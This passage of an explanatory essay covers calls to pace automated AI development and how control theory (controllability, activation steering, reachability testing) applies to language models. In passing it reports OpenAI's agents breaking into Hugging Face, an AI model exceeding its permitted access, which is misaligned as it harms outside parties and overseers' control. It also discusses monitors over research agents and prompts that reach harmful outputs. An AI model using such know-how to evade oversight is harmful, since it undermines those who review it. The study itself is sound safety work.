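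In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". His reasons were that AI had begun to build its successors across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, also describes a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

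Other leaders objected, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). President Donald Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

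OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it to. But a company that fears losing its lead has the strongest reason to continue when progress is fastest, which is also when a pause might matter most. Independent evaluators can warn a company of a danger, but they can't make it stop unless someone gives them that power. They may also be unable to tell the public much, as the redactions in METR's assessment show.

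Anthropic raised the objection that pausing alone would only change which company leads. A laboratory that is six months ahead and stops for a year will restart six months behind if its rival keeps up its pace. Burtsev's analysis suggests that the rival would also slow down, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory's improvement would amplify itself in isolation, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. If one of them stops, the other is left with 0.7. With ten laboratories, one pause would make much less difference, so the case for a joint agreement gets stronger as the number of competitors grows.

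A joint agreement needs measurements that the parties can trust. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help to verify Anthropic's figures, but an agreement would need similar access at rival companies, including those in other countries.

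Slowing down also delays whatever good the new systems would do. And if companies keep buying chips during a pause in training, they may make up some of the lost time when they restart.

Companies also have a commercial reason to remove human review, which limits how fast the loop can run and is one of the ways people find out what AI systems are doing. Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents do research and engineering on its main internal platform at any time. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of their work each week and pass about 50 of those to people. If Anthropic also let AI systems approve the code that now waits for human reviewers, the loop would run faster and fewer people would see what passed through it.

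## Whether a learned model can be controlled in the engineer's sense

Reviews, monitors and pauses help only if people have some action available that can change whatever is going wrong. Around 1960 the Hungarian-born American engineer Rudolf Kalman defined this condition exactly. A system is *controllable* if some sequence of the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if the known inputs and the outputs over a finite time are enough to work out its internal state.

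Neither property is the same as stability. A broom balanced on a hand is unstable but controllable. A pendulum swinging to rest inside a sealed box is stable, but nobody outside can control it. Controllability also differs from obedience, because it requires only that some input would produce the desired result. A car is fully controllable even if it turns left when the driver steers right, or if the driver has stolen it.

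### A rank test on two temperatures

Suppose an office stands above a closed cellar full of damp hay, which is heating up by itself. Let x be the number of degrees by which the office is too warm, and z the same for the cellar. An air conditioner adds or removes u degrees in the office each hour, so

x(n+1) = 0.5x(n) + u(n) and z(n+1) = 1.2z(n).

If the cellar starts 1 degree too warm, it is 6.2 degrees too warm after 10 hours and 38 after 20. The input u does not appear in the cellar's equation, so the air conditioner cannot change these numbers.

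Kalman's test finds such gaps in systems with too many equations to check by eye. One unit of input moves the state (x, z) by (1, 0), and an hour later that push has become (0.5, 0). If A stands for the rule that carries the state forward and B for the immediate effect of the input, these two pushes are B and AB. A system with N state variables and one input is controllable if

B, AB, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B

point in N independent directions. The number of independent directions is the *rank*. Here both pushes affect only the office, so the rank is 1, and controllability requires 2.

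Observability has a matching test. If the only thermometer is in the office, its reading depends on the state with weights (1, 0), and the reading an hour later depends on the original state with weights (0.5, 0). Both give z zero weight, so the rank is again 1, and the thermometer gives the same readings whatever the cellar's temperature.

A duct between the rooms can change either result. In the table, a downward duct adds a tenth of x to the cellar's equation, and an upward duct adds a tenth of z to the office's.

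| Ducts | Rank for control | Rank for observation | Can the building's manager stop the cellar heating up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | No |
| Downward only | 2 | 1 | Not reliably, without a cellar thermometer |
| Upward only | 1 | 2 | No, though he can see it happening |
| Both | 2 | 2 | Yes |

A manager with only the downward duct can act but doesn't know what is needed, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, while a manager with only the upward duct knows what is needed but cannot act, like the paralysed man.

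A system can pass the test and still be uncontrollable in practice. With the downward duct and a cellar 1 degree too warm, the air conditioner can return both rooms to normal in two hours by removing 14.4 degrees from the office and then adding 7.2. If the duct adds only a thousandth of x, the rank is still 2, but the figures become 1,440 and 720 degrees. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) similarly cautions that one kind of neural network can pass both tests and still be *ill-conditioned*, or very close to failing them.

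Failing the test can also be harmless. If the hay were cooling by a tenth every hour, the cellar would be just as uncontrollable but would return to normal by itself. Engineers therefore often require only *stabilisability*, which means that the inputs can affect every part that would not settle on its own.

### State, input and output in a language model

To ask whether a language model is controllable, we must first define its state, input and output. Researchers have defined these in several ways.

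| What is being controlled | One step | State | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | One token | All the tokens so far | A token the user adds | The last few tokens |
| A conversation | One turn | The conversation so far | The user's message | A score for the reply, such as its formality |
| The network while it runs | One layer | The numbers passing through the network | A change to those numbers | The strength of some feature |
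| Training | One update | The parameters | The update | A test score |

A result for one of these systems does not apply to another. For example, a developer can change every parameter but may not know which change would make the model more honest. Users cannot change the parameters, though they can influence every reply.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, formally defined controllability for text generation. At each step, the user either adds a token or lets the model generate one. Unlike Kalman's system, this one has a state that is made of separate tokens and keeps growing. The *reachable set* contains every output that some prompt can produce, excluding cases where the user simply types the output. A model is *output controllable* if every possible output is reachable from every starting text. Since nobody can check that, the paper proposed a practical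 measure, the share of chosen outputs in a dataset that prompts of limited length fail to produce. In the experiments, short prompts could often make the model produce a chosen next token, sometimes even one that was initially among the least likely.

Full controllability of this kind would be bad in a public chatbot, because for any harmful text there would be a prompt that produces it. A developer wants such texts to be unreachable through the public's prompts, while keeping strong control through training and other inputs that the public can't use.

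*Taming AI Bots* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. Bhargava and colleagues objected that restricting the definition to meaningful text leaves out strange inputs and outputs. The objection is a good one for safety, because an attacker's prompt doesn't have to make sense.

### Measuring what inputs can reach

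Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measured reachable outputs without any equations for the model. They divide the range of outputs into N bins, send the model m randomly chosen inputs, and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least p, all m replies miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is at most N times that, so to keep it below δ they need

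m ≥ ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p),

and at least N trials in any case. With 10 bins and p and δ both at 5 per cent, 104 trials are enough. The researchers repeat this from many different openings to a conversation, and estimate which outputs are reachable from nearly all of them.

In their main experiment, they asked three small language models to write a story at a requested formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a separate neural network. After each attempt, they told the model the requested score and the score it got. Without examples in the request, no model could cover the whole range within five turns, and all three tended towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

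The models often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both the target and the score they had achieved. Larger models in the Qwen family covered more of the formality range, but the one with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. A model can therefore be controllable, in the sense that it can reach every level of formality, without producing the level people ask for.

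Results also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a requested length. The image generator that was best at drawing a requested number of objects, from 0 to 20, was typically off by 3.5 objects. Control over where an object appeared in the image was worse.

Other researchers measure how far inputs can move a network's internal units. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses a linear approximation of a network near one particular input and scores each unit by adding up the squares of its responses to the input variables. If a unit moves by twice the change in one variable and by the same amount as the change in another, it scores 2² + 1², or 5. A matching score measures how strongly each unit affects the output. Both scores apply only near the chosen input.

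*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) instead examines how the units vary across a whole dataset and keeps the few directions that account for nearly all the variation. According to the paper, a direction may vary a lot but barely affect the output. For instance, an image classifier's units might vary with a photograph's brightness even though brightness doesn't affect the answer. "Reachable" is also narrower here than in Kalman's definition, because a direction that the dataset hardly moves might respond strongly to an unusual input. Missing such a direction is acceptable when the aim is to shrink a network, but the unusual input may be the one that matters in a safety test.

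Kalman's definitions of controllability and observability apply most naturally to Mamba, a type of language model that compresses the text so far into a hidden state of fixed size. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains that in a highly controllable Mamba model the input tokens strongly shape this hidden state, and in a highly observable one the hidden state shows clearly in the predictions. If observability is low, the hidden state may contain information that the predictions barely reveal.

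### Feedback controllers inside the network

As a language model processes a token, each layer turns one list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. In *activation steering*, researchers record these activations for two contrasting sets of examples, such as toxic and harmless text, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs makes the output more like one set than the other, without changing the model's parameters.

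*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several popular steering methods are forms of *proportional* control, which corrects by a fixed multiple of the error. Such a controller leaves some error, as Watt's governor did under a heavy load. If every layer adds 0.1 to the error and the correction removes half of what was there before, the error settles at 0.2, where the amount removed equals the amount added.

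The standard remedy in industry is a *PID controller*, which adds two terms. The integral term adds up past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is gone, but this tends to cause overshooting. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues proved that even the integral term can't remove disturbances in directions that the added vector doesn't affect, which is the same problem as with the cellar.

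In a test on 1,000 prompts known to draw toxic replies from language models, PID steering cut the share of replies that a classifier rated as toxic from 4.17 to 0.51 per cent for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent for Llama3-8B. The best earlier method got 0.68 and 1.21 per cent. Given the stated uncertainties, PID's advantage over that method is much less certain than its advantage over no steering. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama.

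When a language model rather than the classifier judged the replies, toxicity fell from 13.42 to 2.90 per cent for Gemma and from 15.00 to 4.36 per cent for Llama. Steering clearly works by either measure, but the remaining toxicity depends heavily on the sensor used to measure it. In an image generator, stronger steering gradually made pictures look more "cyberpunk" or "steampunk", but they matched their original descriptions less closely.

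In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that PID steering is effectively open-loop, because it calculates its corrections in advance from average examples. Suppose the target strength of some feature is 5, and its strength is 4 in one text and 1 in another. A correction based on the average adds 2.5 to both, giving 6.5 and 3.5. A controller that measures the feature in each text as it goes adds 1 to the first and 4 to the second, bringing both to 5.

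Their own controller does measure as it goes. If z is the list of activations at some layer, v the direction of the feature, and β the target strength, it adds

(β − v·z)Kv,

where v·z is the measured strength. To choose the gain K, they use the *linear quadratic regulator*, a method that goes back to Kalman, which keeps both the errors and the corrections small. It requires a linear model of every layer. The layers are not linear, but Skifstad and colleagues found that a given layer responds to small changes in much the same way across the activations that occur in practice, so one linear approximation per layer works well. They report better control of toxicity and truthfulness than earlier steering methods, and they derived worst-case limits on how far the feature can end up from its target.

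These limits apply to a number inside the network while it produces one token. The controller plans for each token separately, so the limits do not cover the finished answer. They also apply to truthfulness only if the feature's direction corresponds to truthfulness. If the truthful examples also had a more cautious tone, the controller might keep the tone near its target without removing the falsehoods.

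The sensor is easier to trust when the target is physical. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Earlier researchers had steered such models by fixing certain units at a constant value. This often stopped the robot from completing its task, because the correction stayed the same when the situation changed. The new method measures the error at each moment and adjusts the units accordingly. To steer for height, for example, the researchers set the target at twice the starting height.

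### Three programmes for AI safety

*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes work combining control theory with language models as fragmented and lacking a unified framework. Several groups have proposed a framework for AI safety in particular.

Perrier's *alignment control stack* divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to government and society. For each layer, researchers would specify the state, what they can measure and what they can change. If they all used the same mathematical language, they could work out how a change at one layer affects the others. For example, a badly designed supply of training data can undermine a good safety filter.

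Perrier illustrates this with a two-layer toy model but reports no experiment. Training updates a list of parameters, w, and the model's behaviour is a single score, y, equal to a fixed weighted sum of the parameters plus noise. A *Kalman filter* estimates w by repeatedly correcting its prediction with new readings of y, and a controller then chooses the next update.

This example fails Kalman's observability test. Suppose there are two parameters and the score is their sum. A score of 4 could come from 3 and 1 or from 1 and 3. The parameters stay the same between updates apart from noise, so later scores measure the same sum and never separate the two cases. The observability matrix has rank 1 however many parameters there are. Noise also keeps changing the difference between the parameters, so the uncertainty about that difference grows without limit and the filter never reaches the steady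 setting that the derivation uses. A developer could avoid this problem by reading the parameters directly, but would still need to know how they determine behaviour, which the toy model takes as given.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) call their programme *data control* in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. They want general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity that engineers can adapt to each kind of AI system, as they already do for machines. One obstacle is that control methods rely on explicit equations, while a neural network's rule is implicit in its parameters. The terms also have different meanings in the two fields. Some AI researchers call a model stable if it still works when the data change, whereas control engineers call a system stable if disturbances die away over time. The engineers' definition does not apply to a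 program that labels one photograph and stops.

Data control therefore sorts AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones before defining their properties. This could prevent confusion, such as a regulator asking for proof of "stability" and receiving the wrong kind of evidence. But the programme provides a vocabulary and a classification, and leaves most of the specific definitions for later work. Until someone writes them, an engineer can't use the programme to show that a particular system is safe.

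Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply cybernetics to AI agents. They treat the text in the agent's working memory as the state, the language model as the controller, and the results of the agent's actions as feedback. They turn six laws of cybernetics into six design principles. One principle addresses what they call feedback blindness, in which an agent repeats its plan despite receiving an error message. They recommend software that makes the agent acknowledge each result before it plans the next action.

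Another principle concerns goal drift. After hours of work, an agent's memory may be so full of intermediate results that the original task has little influence. Wang and colleagues propose a fast loop that repeatedly reminds the agent of the task, and a slow loop that revises the goal or asks a person when the fast one keeps failing. The two loops resemble the two levels of Ashby's homeostat.

These recommendations are sensible, and the paper discusses how they would apply to writing code, operating computers and automated research. As a position paper, it argues for the principles but does not measure their effect. The fast loop also needs a way to detect drift. If an agent fixing a bug starts editing a second file, it may have strayed from the task, or the bug may be in that file. Wang and colleagues describe a region within which the goal is safe, but they do not explain how to measure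 an agent's distance from the region's edge.

### Guarantees without an exact model

All three programmes face the same objection. In control engineering, a guarantee depends on a model of the controlled system, an error that a sensor can measure, and a limit on the disturbances. An autopilot's designer has equations for the aircraft, an instrument that shows its heading, and a figure for the strongest gust. A general-purpose AI system has billions of parameters and no simple equations, people want different things from it in each conversation, and anyone can type anything into it.

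Perrier replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems as well as fully known ones. *Robust control*, for instance, requires only a range that contains the true value. Suppose a quantity multiplies itself at each step by an unknown factor between 1 and 1.4, and a controller subtracts 1.2 times its current value. Whatever the factor, at most 0.2 of the quantity remains after each step, so it shrinks toward zero. If disturbances also add at most 1 per step, it ends up within 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, of zero. This guarantee holds only if the range is correct. If the factor were 2.3, the same controller would leave 1.1 times the quantity at every step, and the quantity would grow without limit.

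The limits that Skifstad and colleagues derived are of this type. They allow for errors in the linear approximation, which the researchers found to be small on the activations they examined. But an unusual prompt might produce activations that nobody has examined. Early adaptive controllers also had correct proofs, and became unstable when conditions went beyond what the proofs assumed.

*GenCtrl* represents the data-driven response, since its guarantee requires no model of the system. But the guarantee holds only for the kinds of input that the tester chose to sample, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not cover any output rarer than a threshold p. If replies are sorted only into safe and unsafe, finding an unsafe reply that follows one message in a million would take about 3.7 million trials from each opening. An attacker could find it sooner by searching for it instead of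 choosing messages at random.

Perrier also points to *model predictive control*, which plans a short way ahead using an approximate model, takes one step, and plans again with new measurements. Ullrich and colleagues mention safety filters based on this method, and researchers already use such filters with some learning systems. A self-driving car could have a neural network that proposes when to accelerate and a filter that checks whether the car could still stop. The filter relies on the physics of braking and the measured distance to the car in front, so it does not need to model the network.

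These replies show that control theory can be useful without an exact model. They also reduce the problem of disturbances to finding a limit that holds, which is possible in some settings. They do much less about the missing error signal. Perrier rightly argues that any optimisation method suffers if its goal is badly specified, and that robust methods can allow for uncertainty about the goal. But someone still has to describe the range of possible goals and measure how far the system is from them.

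Guarantees are therefore most realistic for parts of an AI system where the error is easy to define. A shop can prove that its AI system will never refund more than £100 a day by putting that limit in the payment software. The proof assumes that every refund goes through that software, but it doesn't require a theory of the language model. No similar limit ensures that the shop's customers get good advice.

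### Whether cybernetics still has something to add

The American statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a sceptical answer in an online notebook entry drafted in the 1990s. He described cybernetics as a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". It had produced good work and about a dozen useful ideas, but the work did not form a single subject. He argued that a general study of abstract machines turns into the theory of dynamics or of computation. Control and communication work quite differently in animals, machines and societies, and share only very general features, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information. Shalizi thought the fields that needed these ideas had already absorbed them, and that anyone who expected more from cybernetics had to prove it.

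The research on language models mostly supports him. The studies with measured results used specific tools that engineers and statisticians had developed in their own fields, such as PID control, the linear quadratic regulator and statistical sampling. None of the results depends on a law that covers nerves, governors and markets.

In August 2021 Shalizi added that his judgement had been "a little harsh". He now thought he had been too optimistic in assuming that people already understood the need for a working feedback channel wherever it mattered. Feedback blindness in AI agents is an example of this problem, since the error message arrives but does not affect what the agent does next. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem when they misjudged the alert in June 2026.
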